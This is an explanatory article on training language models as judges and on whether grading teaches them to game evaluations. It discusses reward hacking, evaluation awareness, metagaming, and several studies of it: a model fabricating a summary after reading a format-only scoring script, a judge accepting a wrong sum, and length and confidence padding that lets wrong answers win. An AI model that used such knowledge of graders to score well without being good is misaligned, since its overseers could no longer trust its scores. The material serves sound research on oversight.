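# Evaluator training as a source of oversight knowledge and evaluation awareness

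## How a language model is trained to grade other models

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers now use other language models to do much of the work of checking how good the results are. Training a model to grade might also teach it which criteria evaluators use, how oversight works, and what a test looks like. That model, or a later one built from it, might then be able to use this knowledge to score well without being good.

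A judge is a model that grades, ranks or critiques the outputs of AI models, and a policy (a term from reinforcement learning) is a model that produces those outputs. The same network can fill both roles.

Judges probably matter most in training. The model being trained (the policy) writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simple program can often score arithmetic or code, but no such program exists for essays, so a judge scores them instead. Judges also score benchmarks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests its models on Arena-Hard-V2, a set of 750 difficult questions and creative-writing prompts for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the default grader. Judges are also used to check models' conduct. In the safety work on Kimi K2,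 a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one model wrote attempts to get past the safeguards, a second answered them, and a judge decided whether each attack had worked.

A score is a proxy for quality, so a policy can learn to raise its score without improving the quality of its output. This is called gaming, or reward hacking when the score is a training reward. Liu and colleagues observed this with their simpler judges. The policy's scores from the judge used to train it kept rising while its scores from a stronger reference judge fell.

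### The parts of a training example

Many judges are general-purpose models that a developer has given a grading prompt but no special training. Developers train a judge when they want its grades to agree with a particular standard, usually human preferences or the verdicts of a stronger model.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a data set whose parts are easy to see.

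- The instruction. In one case a user needs to install version 5.2.7 of Celery, a Python library for running background jobs.
- The rubric, a written list of criteria. Here it has two hard criteria (activate a Python 3.8 environment; give the exact installation command with support for the Redis database) and four soft ones covering compatibility, troubleshooting and verification. Hard criteria have a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1.
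- The candidate answer. Questions in the finished set come with four. Models wrote three of these with the rubric in view: one to earn full marks, one to earn very few, one to comply in part. A small model wrote the fourth without seeing the rubric.
- The reference grade. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, marked every criterion Yes or No for every answer.

The overall score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

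R = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that gave the right Celery command, forgot the environment and met three of the soft criteria would get (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6. The judge's training example puts the instruction, the answer and the whole rubric in the prompt, and the target is the list of six verdicts.

Other recipes vary the prompt and the target. *Prometheus* (2023), an early open judge, adds a reference answer worth full marks and a description of each of five score levels to the prompt, and its target is written feedback followed by a number. Liu and colleagues' prompt contains general rules instead of a rubric for each question. Their target is the whole number from 0 to 9 that gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model, gave the answer.

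Some training recipes also include the stronger judge's reasoning. *MentalHospital* (2026) collected reasoning and scores from five leading models to train a judge of simulated psychiatric consultations, and kept only the reasoning that led to the consensus score. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on criterion-by-criterion checks from a 32-billion-parameter model, using only the checks consistent with known preferences. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2%.

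The reference grade is GPT-4o's judgment of the answer, and it can be wrong. When Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, they agreed with about 91% of them by weight, and most disagreements were over soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. A judge trained on these labels learns GPT-4o's standard, including its quirks.

### What the loss and the reward ask for

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given outputs. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

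L = −Σ log p(vₜ | x, v₁ … vₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and v₁, v₂ and so on are the tokens (pieces of words) of the reference verdict. Training lowers the loss by making each token of the verdict more probable. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, computed the loss on the target alone, which is common practice. The model then gets no direct practice in writing the rubric or the candidate answer, only in using them to reach a verdict. If the target is a bare score, the route to it stays open. If the target includes a stronger judge's reasoning, the model learns to reproduce the argument as well.

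On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) works on outputs that the model has just produced itself. The model grades the same answer several times, a formula rewards each grading, and the algorithm shifts probability towards those that did better than the group's average. For judges that reason before scoring, Liu and colleagues ran this stage after SFT, with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the model's score and s the reference score; an output without a valid score gets −1. If the reference is 6, a grade of 6 earns 1, a grade of 4 earns 0.95 and a grade of 0 earns 0.56. The reasoning doesn't enter the formula at all. Most of the improvement from this stage turned out to be in formatting: after SFT, 5 to 10% of gradings came out malformed, and RL brought that below 1%.

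A judge rewarded only for agreement can be right by luck, especially when it only has to choose the better of two answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those made by one small specialised judge. In one example, the judge correctly picks the better of two essays on the French Revolution because of its structure, but calls both factually correct when the other contains errors. To address this, the researchers give a bonus for critiques that make the same main points as a human's.

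A judge can learn to predict an evaluator's verdicts without learning the evaluator's reasons. If it learns which surface features go with high grades, it learns less about quality, but those features are still useful for gaming an evaluation.

### What the data can reveal about oversight

Most of these examples concern the quality of ordinary answers, but they also contain a fair amount of information about how evaluators work, most obviously the criteria they use. In the prompt that Yuan and colleagues used, an answer earns points for relevance, coverage and usefulness, then a fourth point that depends partly on whether it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective.

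Some grading prompts also give the judge a short list of exploits that policies have tried or that developers expect. Liu and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to check whether the candidate is crafted to win a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. They added this rule, along with markers showing where the candidate begins and ends, because policies in early experiments had produced such outputs. To defend against reward hacking, Kimi K2's rubrics forbid opening with a compliment or explaining why the response is good.

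Graders also see test material. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write pairs of ethical dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether an AI agent has proper authorisation, together with a rubric for each. The grader sees both the dilemma and its rubric. The grading format is also informative, because a verdict on each criterion leaves different things unchecked than a single overall score does.

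A judge meant to catch misconduct would presumably be trained on transcripts of policies lying or breaking rules, with labels showing which details revealed the misconduct. The recipes above include less information about monitoring, and not every judge's training data contains much of it.

### What stays in the prompt and what enters the weights

Much of this information is in the prompt, which the model does not retain after the call ends. Only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, persist between calls. A judge that receives its rubric in every prompt can grade without memorising it.

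Besides fine-tuning their judges, Xie and colleagues trained probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The model's weights stay frozen, so a probe can turn it into a judge without teaching it anything. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the data set described above, SFT raised the accuracy of the written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902. The probe scored 0.875 on the original model and 0.845 on the fine-tuned one. Most likely, SFT taught the model to express a judgement already present in its activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT slightly lowered the accuracy of the written verdicts, from 0.888 to 0.846. The criteria were in the prompt throughout, though, so the experiment can't show whether the weights also stored any of them.

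With Liu and colleagues' recipe, the model has to store more of the grading standard in its weights. General rules about helpfulness and accuracy don't define the boundary between a 6 and a 7. The model has to learn that boundary from about 164,000 training examples, and after training it exists only in the weights.

Developers can also deliberately move criteria from the prompt into a model's weights by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the teacher's instructions include the rubric and how much each criterion counts, and the teacher writes answers meant to satisfy it. The student trains on those answers without the rubric, so it practises meeting criteria it never sees. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answers itself, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards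 the teacher's. Both versions train a policy rather than a judge, but the technique could also train a judge.

### One model as both judge and policy

For a long time, developers usually kept the grader separate from the model it graded. They trained a reward model on human preferences, froze it, and trained the policy against it. *CriticGen* (2026) still describes this separation as typical.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the alternative back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which written principles guide a model's feedback on outputs. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues extended the idea with a method they called self-rewarding. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Adding the grading examples left the model's answers about as good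 as before. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them itself. The best and worst answers were used for preference training, which makes the model more likely to produce the better answer and less likely to produce the worse one. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its grading had also improved. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the model also evaluates its own judgements.

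A model that both answers and grades is not always trained to grade. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, a single 27-billion-parameter model designs the tasks, verifies them, grades the responses and learns from the grades, but the updates come only from its responses to the dilemmas, not from its grading. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains both skills, using RL to reward a model for solving mathematics problems and for critiquing its own steps correctly. With SFT alone, the model judged only 4% of its answers wrong. The full method raised this to 21%, compared with a true figure of 29%.

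Large developers have adopted trained evaluators. Kimi's announcement of K2 describes a model that acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, giving feedback based on rubrics. Moonshot first used preference data during supervised fine-tuning to teach K2 to criticise. During reinforcement learning, K2 compared pairs of its own answers. Moonshot kept updating the critic on tasks where a program could check the result, so that its judgments of essays would stay tied to objective results.

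*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the clearest case. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation guided by a rubric. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek applies RL directly to its evaluations as well as to its answers, so both kinds of training change the same weights. What the policy learns from grading is therefore stored in the weights that also produce its answers, though it may not affect those answers.

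DeepSeek says the arrangement makes scoring robust and requires few human annotations. Its description of the method doesn't compare the arrangement with using a separate judge, so it is better evidence that developers use the practice than of its effects. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that rewards may be less accurate when one model fills both roles, and Shan and Shao point to feedback loops when criteria and policy change together.

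The model that DeepSeek released is one step removed from all this. The shared judge belongs to a stage in which DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains. On-policy distillation then merged more than ten of these teachers into a single student by minimising

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where KL measures how far the student's next-token probabilities lie from a given teacher's, on text that the student wrote, and wᵢ is the weight of that teacher. Whatever the practice in judging did to the specialists, this stage can pass it on only through the probabilities they assign to the student's own words.

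## The argument that grading teaches gaming, premise by premise

Even in DeepSeek's specialists, which use the same weights to grade and to answer, there are several steps between learning to grade and scoring well without being good. The argument has four premises.

1. Judge training adds oversight knowledge that the model lacked. (Oversight knowledge is knowledge of the criteria evaluators apply and of how they grade, monitor and test.)
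2. The model can draw on this knowledge when it answers as well as when it grades.
3. The model uses the knowledge to game.
4. The knowledge or the gaming passes to the judge's descendants, meaning models that start from its weights, learn from its outputs or train on its grades.

No published experiment seems to test the whole argument, and most pieces of evidence bear on only one or two premises.

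Different conclusions require different premises. Premise 1 alone implies that the judge is well informed, which is what the developer wanted. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the model might be able to game an evaluation when it answers. Concluding that its scores overstate its quality also requires premise 3. Many judges, however, only grade, and the developer uses the grades. Even if such a judge knew every weakness of an evaluation, that knowledge would matter only through premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 would then need to hold for the descendant but not for the judge.

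The word "lacked" in premise 1 matters because if a model already knew everything that judge training could teach it, keeping it away from grading would do nothing to stop it from gaming its evaluations.

### What a judge might learn

Most obviously, a judge could learn the criteria, including their weights and thresholds. It might also learn who or what checks an output, when the check happens and what follows from it. And it might learn what tests look like, since evaluation prompts often differ from real users' requests.

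*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an early essay on the subject, lists what a model would need to know to deceive its developers: the behaviour that human overseers encourage, roughly how they might read its internal activations to catch it, and how to tell real deployment from training. The essay proposes removing documents with this information from the training data. Training a model as a judge instead teaches it at least the criteria that overseers use to decide which behaviour to encourage.

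Knowing the grading process is quite different from knowing what a good answer is. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a data-entry job in which each task had its own text file and one of the files was empty. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Knowing how little the script checked helped the model do this in a way that no rubric for summaries would have.

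Premise 1 is much more plausible for criteria than for process, because the usual training recipes include a lot about criteria and little about process. It is harder to say whether the premise holds for what tests look like, because a judge may see thousands of test items but usually has no real requests to compare them with.

### Knowing, being able and being inclined

A student can know that an examiner likes short answers and still be unable to write one. Knowledge and skill are separate in models too, and Atla's *Inferring the Overseer* describes a planned experiment that would measure each. To test knowledge, the researchers would ask a model which of several evaluator models is grading it, and see whether it does better than chance. To test skill, they would tell it the truth about its evaluator in some conversations and something false in others, and see whether it scores higher when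 told the truth.

A model with the knowledge and the skill might still never use them if it lacks the disposition. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a case where disposition changed with little change in skill. During reinforcement learning, a model remarked more and more often that a scenario looked like a test, while its ability to identify tests when asked hardly improved. Premise 3 requires both skill and disposition, so it may fail for a weak model that lacks the skill or a well-behaved model that lacks the disposition.

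Four terms for what models do with such knowledge often get run together, but each can occur without the other three.

- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a prompt announces a multiple-choice exam. The model registers this and picks the answer it believes to be right.
- Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. Suppose a model at work for a real customer wonders whether a monitor reads its tool calls, and then does what the customer asked for anyway.
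- Reward-seeking is conditioning behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. Suppose a company tells a model that software reviews all its live reports and prefers those with a summary. The model adds a summary for the software's sake and would drop it if the software's preference changed. The readers want a summary too, so the model has gamed nothing.
- Reward hacking (gaming a training reward) can be a mere habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the case of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about the reward.

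The last example raises a problem for anyone looking for evidence of premise 3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly. Neither condition depends on what the model knows. If a former judge turned out to game its evaluations, it might be using what it learned from grading, or it might have picked up a habit that happened to score well. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

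### Whether the model knew it already

The main objection to premise 1 is that models have already met the subject in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn from a huge body of text. That text includes marking schemes, software tests, papers on judge models and long arguments about how to oversee AI. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models get their concepts of tests and evaluators from this text. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen whichever concepts help to earn reward.

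Later training probably teaches a model more about what raters like, even if the model never grades. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) had Qwen3 models, a family of open models from Alibaba, judge pairs of answers by a stated criterion. They were consistently less accurate when the criterion favoured the less popular kind of answer, probably because their alignment training had taught them what most people prefer. The probes that Xie and colleagues trained also support this, since the smaller model's activations contained most of the judgement before any fine-tuning.

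The reply is that some oversight knowledge isn't in public text. Even the 2023 essay, which proposed that developers filter their training data, said that "much (but not all)" of this knowledge was already there, and suggested that exact test protocols might be too sensitive to show even to an AI that helps with safety research. Private rubrics, pass marks and unreleased test questions are likely examples of knowledge that isn't public. Developers also have a good reason to show such things to a judge. *Graders Should Cheat* found that models grade graduate-level physics and olympiad mathematics better when they have the reference solution or guidelines written for the problem, which the model being graded doesn't see. With that help, a weaker model can even grade a stronger one.

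Some of the standard may not be written down anywhere. A rubric can ask for both safety and concision without settling which matters more when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can then silently trade one off against the other, and that many different weightings would satisfy the rubric equally well. A new judge trained on these verdicts could learn the weighting from the labels, but it can't have learned it from pretraining text, because nobody wrote it down.

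A model can absorb private standards into its weights and repeat them in conversation. In *Claude's new constitution*, the blogger Willison (2026) recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Leaked soul doc reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss first noticed the model inventing fragments of the document, then pieced the text together from several copies of the model. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and it published the full version in January 2026.

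This is only a loose parallel to judge training. Anthropic meant the model to absorb the document, whereas a typical judge only reads its rubric in the prompt. *FairJudge* (2026) comes closer, because some of its training examples require the judge to predict the rubric itself.

The objection looks right about general knowledge. A modern model doesn't need judge training to learn that graders exist or that they favor clear, relevant answers. Judge training can add more specific knowledge, such as a particular developer's threshold or the answer key to a particular test. Such details help with gaming only if the model later faces the same rubric or test, or one much like it.

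### Whether the knowledge has honest uses

Students who have read the marking scheme usually write better exam answers, and this isn't generally considered cheating. A model also has to know a standard to meet it. So premises 1 and 2 could both be true, and the model's scores could rise because its answers had improved.

The honest and dishonest versions can produce the same behavior. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and starts writing loops that way. It may be doing so to please the grader, or because it has inferred that the user would like the same thing. Højmark and colleagues call the second case belief transfer.

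NIST, the US standards body, asks that the scoring functions in AI evaluations capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. When a scoring function fails to do so, knowing how it works can help a model score higher without doing better by the standard the score is meant to measure. For example, knowing that a script checks only the format can raise a summary's score but doesn't make the summary better. In another of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, the model works in customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that sends the link less often to angry customers gets better ratings without helping the customers.

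A model that is answering therefore has many honest uses for knowledge of the criteria, but almost none for knowledge of where a measure falls short of its standard. Judge training supplies mostly the first kind, which should make premise 3 less worrying than it sounds. The exception is a grading prompt that warns of known tricks, such as the rule Liu and colleagues added against answers crafted to win a high score. The warning is meant to close a gap in the measure, but the judge also learns about the gap, which may still be open in other evaluations.

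### An examiner who later sits the exam

DeepSeek has built almost exactly this. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to judge mathematical proofs, using grades from human experts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then started a proof generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. They wanted the model to be "explicitly aware of its reward function", so that it could earn reward by reasoning instead of by trial and error.

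Premise 2 did not come for free. When the researchers asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. If that generator had started from the verifier's weights, as in the finished recipe, then much of its rigour as a judge failed to carry over to its own work. Shao and colleagues' remedy was to pay for honest self-assessment. Leaving out a check on the format, the reward was

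R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gave itself, and m is a grade for the quality of the self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains the faults correctly, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof that it recognises as perfect earns 1.

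Premise 3 seems to have been false here. DeepSeek had given this model about as much information about its grader as a developer could, yet human experts judged that its best proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

The verifier's training initially rewarded only the right score, which let it invent flaws, a weakness similar to the one Wang and colleagues found in other judges. The researchers trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real, and added its verdict to the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of its scores.

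The same may not be true of essays. Experts can determine whether a proof is sound, so a generator has little to gain from anything except soundness. But someone who has graded essays and later takes the exam would know many ways to please the grader without improving the essay.

### A judge trained against a perfect checker

Suppose the reference grades are always right, as they very nearly are when a program compares a number with an answer key. The judge then learns what a correct answer is. Premise 1 may well be true, but it is harmless as far as the criteria go, because an answer can satisfy them only by being correct. Moonshot had a similar aim when it kept updating K2's critic on tasks that a program could check.

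The value of a perfect checker shows up clearly when a policy trains on one directly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems for 150 steps. With the answer key as its reward, its accuracy on 500 new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. With a judge model as its reward, the same recipe left accuracy flat. At step 57 of one such run the policy produced a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. (A policy a third of the size showed no clear gain from either reward.)

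This case is limited because training a judge against a perfect checker doesn't make the judge perfect. The judge will still make some mistakes, and a policy trained on its grades can find them by chance, without knowing anything about oversight.

A perfect checker also doesn't change what the judge learns about the grading process. The judge might still notice that programs check sums and that nothing comparable checks essays. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that, even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could go wrong when nobody is grading or the grade has no consequences.

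### A judge that cannot state its criteria

According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant way to train a judge with reinforcement learning rewards it only for choosing correctly between two answers. A judge trained this way could give excellent verdicts without being able to say what they are based on, in which case it's unclear whether it has the kind of knowledge that premise 2 requires.

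*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) studied a close analogue using shopping decisions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents. Each agent weighed five attributes, such as a flat's ceiling height, using random weights that never appeared in the training data. The researchers then asked the model, in fresh conversations, how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices, compared with 0.10 before fine-tuning, so the model could partly describe weights it had learned from choices alone.

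The ability to report can develop much later than the ability to choose. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. In an early copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, the choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the model's reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting.

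The researchers' explanation is that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference in layers early enough for its existing verbalization machinery to use. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter model that normally failed did much better when they restricted training to roughly the first quarter to half of its layers. Premise 2 may therefore depend on details such as the judge's size and length of training, even among judges whose verdicts are equally good.

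Training on labels can also teach a model a rule that it applies in other tasks. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models to answer with a single token, 1 or 0, whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model also did better when it could reason before answering, which it had not practised. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, rose from 0.84 to 0.94. Training of this kind also made models less likely to overlook dangerous actions when they summarised transcripts.

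One model even applied the rule to an unrelated question. When asked whether the user was French, it still said yes to the kinds of harm it had seen in training. General instruction training afterwards largely fixed this. However, all these tasks involve assessing someone else's text, so they only partly support premise 2. They don't show that the model writes differently when its own work will be graded.

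A judge may not need to state its criteria to use them. It could write several drafts and keep the one it would grade highest, which is roughly how Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model produced its own training data. Others can also work out the criteria from the labels. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) infers an explicit rubric from 70 pairs of answers with known preferences, without changing any model's weights. If 70 comparisons are enough to recover a usable version of the criteria, then keeping the rubric's text private protects less than it seems to, and a policy that never worked as a judge might learn much the same thing from a few dozen graded examples.

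## Whether training in grading changes how a model answers

Suppose a company pays people to compare pairs of answers. They care most about whether an answer is right, but they also have a weakness for answers that are long and sound sure of themselves. Their choices behave as if each answer had a score

s = 2·correct + 0.5·length + 0.5·confidence

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length and confidence count steps above a plain, neutral answer. They prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead.

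A plain correct answer scores 2 and a plain wrong one scores 0, so the wrong answer beats the correct one σ(−2), or 12%, of the time. Adding two steps of length and three of confidence raises the wrong answer's score to 2.5, and it then wins 62% of the time even though it is still wrong. The same padding also helps correct answers, with a padded one beating a plain one 92% of the time.

To do this deliberately, a model has to know that length and confidence raise the score even when correctness stays the same, and roughly how much of them it takes to make up for a wrong answer. Here, a wrong answer becomes more likely to beat a plain correct one once its length and confidence add up to more than four steps. Any modern model can easily write the padding, but it must also use this knowledge when writing, not only when comparing other people's answers.

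Judge training should supply the weights. When one of two wrong answers is two steps longer than the other, the annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time. A judge that ignores length predicts 50% and has an average loss of 0.69 on such pairs. Learning the weight lowers that loss to 0.58, so training pushes the judge towards learning it. The judge doesn't have to represent length separately from quality, and it couldn't distinguish them if the long answers in its training data were always the correct ones. Premise 1 therefore looks safe for a case like this. Premise 2 is harder to support, because the arithmetic doesn't show whether a weight that the model learned while comparing answers affects the answers it writes.

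### Learning to write programs by ranking them

The best evidence comes from code. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained five models only to rank programs, then checked whether they had also become better at writing them. The method, DuST, starts from about 10,000 competitive programming problems. The model writes 64 programs for each problem, and the researchers run every program and label it correct if it passes all the tests. They then split the programs into groups of four and keep only groups with both correct and incorrect programs. For their main model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, this left about 37,000 groups.

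During training the model sees a problem and four of its own earlier programs, and it outputs an order such as "2, 4, 1, 3". The reward is

R = (correct–incorrect pairs in the right order) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Two correct and two incorrect programs form four pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. If the model ranks the programs in the order correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect, it gets three of the four pairs right and earns 0.75. An output without a valid ranking earns −1. The programs never change, and the model earns nothing for writing one.

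The researchers tested the models on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In the table, ranking quality is NDCG, a measure out of 100 that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. First-try success is the share of problems the model solves when it writes only one program for each. For "best of four", the model writes four programs and submits the one it ranks highest.

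| Model | Ranking quality | First-try success | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 70.1 → 76.3 | 65.4% → 68.5% | 68.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 47.2 → 49.4 | 41.1% → 42.5% | 43.1% → 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.7 → 72.0 | 62.7% → 65.0% | 65.2% → 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.5 → 63.0 | 45.8% → 49.1% | 55.0% → 59.4% |

The gains in first-try success are small, since 3.1 percentage points on 131 problems is about four extra problems. But all four models improved, and they also improved on an older set of problems, by between 0.5 and 3.4 points. For the main model, training in ranking worked slightly better than training on the task itself. When RL rewarded it for writing programs that passed the tests, first-try success reached only 67.1%. So premise 2 holds for correctness in code, because the models could use something they learned from judging when they wrote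 programs.

### Why copying the rankings did not help

Jiao and colleagues also trained the main model by SFT on the same ranking task. The target rankings came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and contained no mistakes. Ranking quality rose from 70.1 to 73.6, but first-try success stayed at 65.4%.

The researchers' explanation is that to rank programs well, a model has to notice what makes a program right or wrong, such as an edge case the code doesn't handle. RL trains the model on its own attempts at judging and adjusts the same parameters it uses to write code, so what it notices as a judge can steer it away from writing flawed programs. With SFT, a model can learn to reproduce good rankings without changing which programs it tends to write. The researchers say they only partly understand the mechanism.

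The SFT run copied another model's rankings and also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of RL versus imitation. A more helpful experiment used RL but rewarded the model only for putting a correct program first. Its rankings were about as good as with the full reward, but its first-try success hardly changed. So RL on a judging task isn't enough by itself to improve first-try success, and the reward apparently has to make the model compare all the candidates.

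SFT on judgments can also improve answers. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of noisy answers to mathematics problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, these models did 4 to 10% better than models trained to imitate correct answers. This may be because a critique of a mathematical solution, unlike a bare ranking or score, usually contains a fair amount of mathematics, so the model gets something like a worked solution along with the verdict.

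If that is right, better critiques should teach more, and there is some evidence that they do. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared training a model on its own critiques with training it on critiques by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, both versions got 23.3% of the problems right at the first attempt. After one round of self-correction, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques reached 40.0% and the version trained on its own reached 33.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

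SFT on critiques had mixed effects on a vision model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GPT's written evaluations of other models' answers. Its average score on tests of perception and general image questions fell from 58.6 to about 57, while its average on image reasoning rose from 42.1 to about 43.5. RL on 40,000 comparisons, with GPT's explanations removed, raised the two averages to 60.7 and 45.8.

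RL on judgments has also worked in mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small Qwen2.5 models only for correctly judging whether their own answers were right, as checked against an answer key. They compared these with models trained for the same number of steps to solve the problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the judge-trained models got 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of the problems right, and the solver-trained models got 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as its solver-trained counterpart, but it did worse on the hardest material, scoring 11.7% on the 2025 AIME against 18.1%.

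The same researchers found fairly direct evidence that a model can use its judging skill while answering. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge solutions recovered much more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve problems.

These results suggest that how a judge is trained matters a good deal for premise 2. A judge trained with SFT to output only scores may answer questions just as it did before. RL on a model's own gradings, which DeepSeek used for the specialists behind V4, is more likely to change its answers.

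### What the same route would carry if the labels were biased

In DuST the labels came from running code, and in the mathematics experiment they came from an answer key. These studies therefore show that a sense of correctness learned from judging can carry over to answering, but they don't show that gaming can carry over too. They found honest use of oversight knowledge, in which the model learned what earns a good grade and wrote better programs. Tests miss some bugs, though, and Jiao and colleagues point out that a program can pass by exploiting a quirk of the test suite. A model that learns to rank such programs highly has learned something about the tests as well as about programming.

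Now suppose the labels had come from the annotators at the start of this section. The reward would count the pairs on which the judge agreed with them. Let the model's answers fall equally into four kinds, correct or wrong and padded or plain, where padding means two steps of length and three of confidence. The scores are then:

- 4.5 for a padded correct answer
- 2.5 for a padded wrong answer
- 2 for a plain correct answer
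- 0 for a plain wrong answer

The judge gets the highest average reward if it ranks the padded wrong answer above the plain correct one.

Suppose also that this training makes the model more likely to write answers it would rank highly, multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βs), where β is the strength of the carry-over. The share of correct answers then rises from 50% to σ(2β), and the share of padded answers from 50% to σ(2.5β). If β is 0.1, these shares are 55% and 56%. The model's answers become both more accurate and more padded, but a benchmark that checks only for correct answers would show only the gain in accuracy.

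In practice the padding would probably grow faster than this, because a model can lengthen any answer but can't solve every problem. The exponential form is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because RL produces it when it rewards the score directly and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. No one seems to have measured β for a judge with biased labels, and it could be close to zero for features like length.

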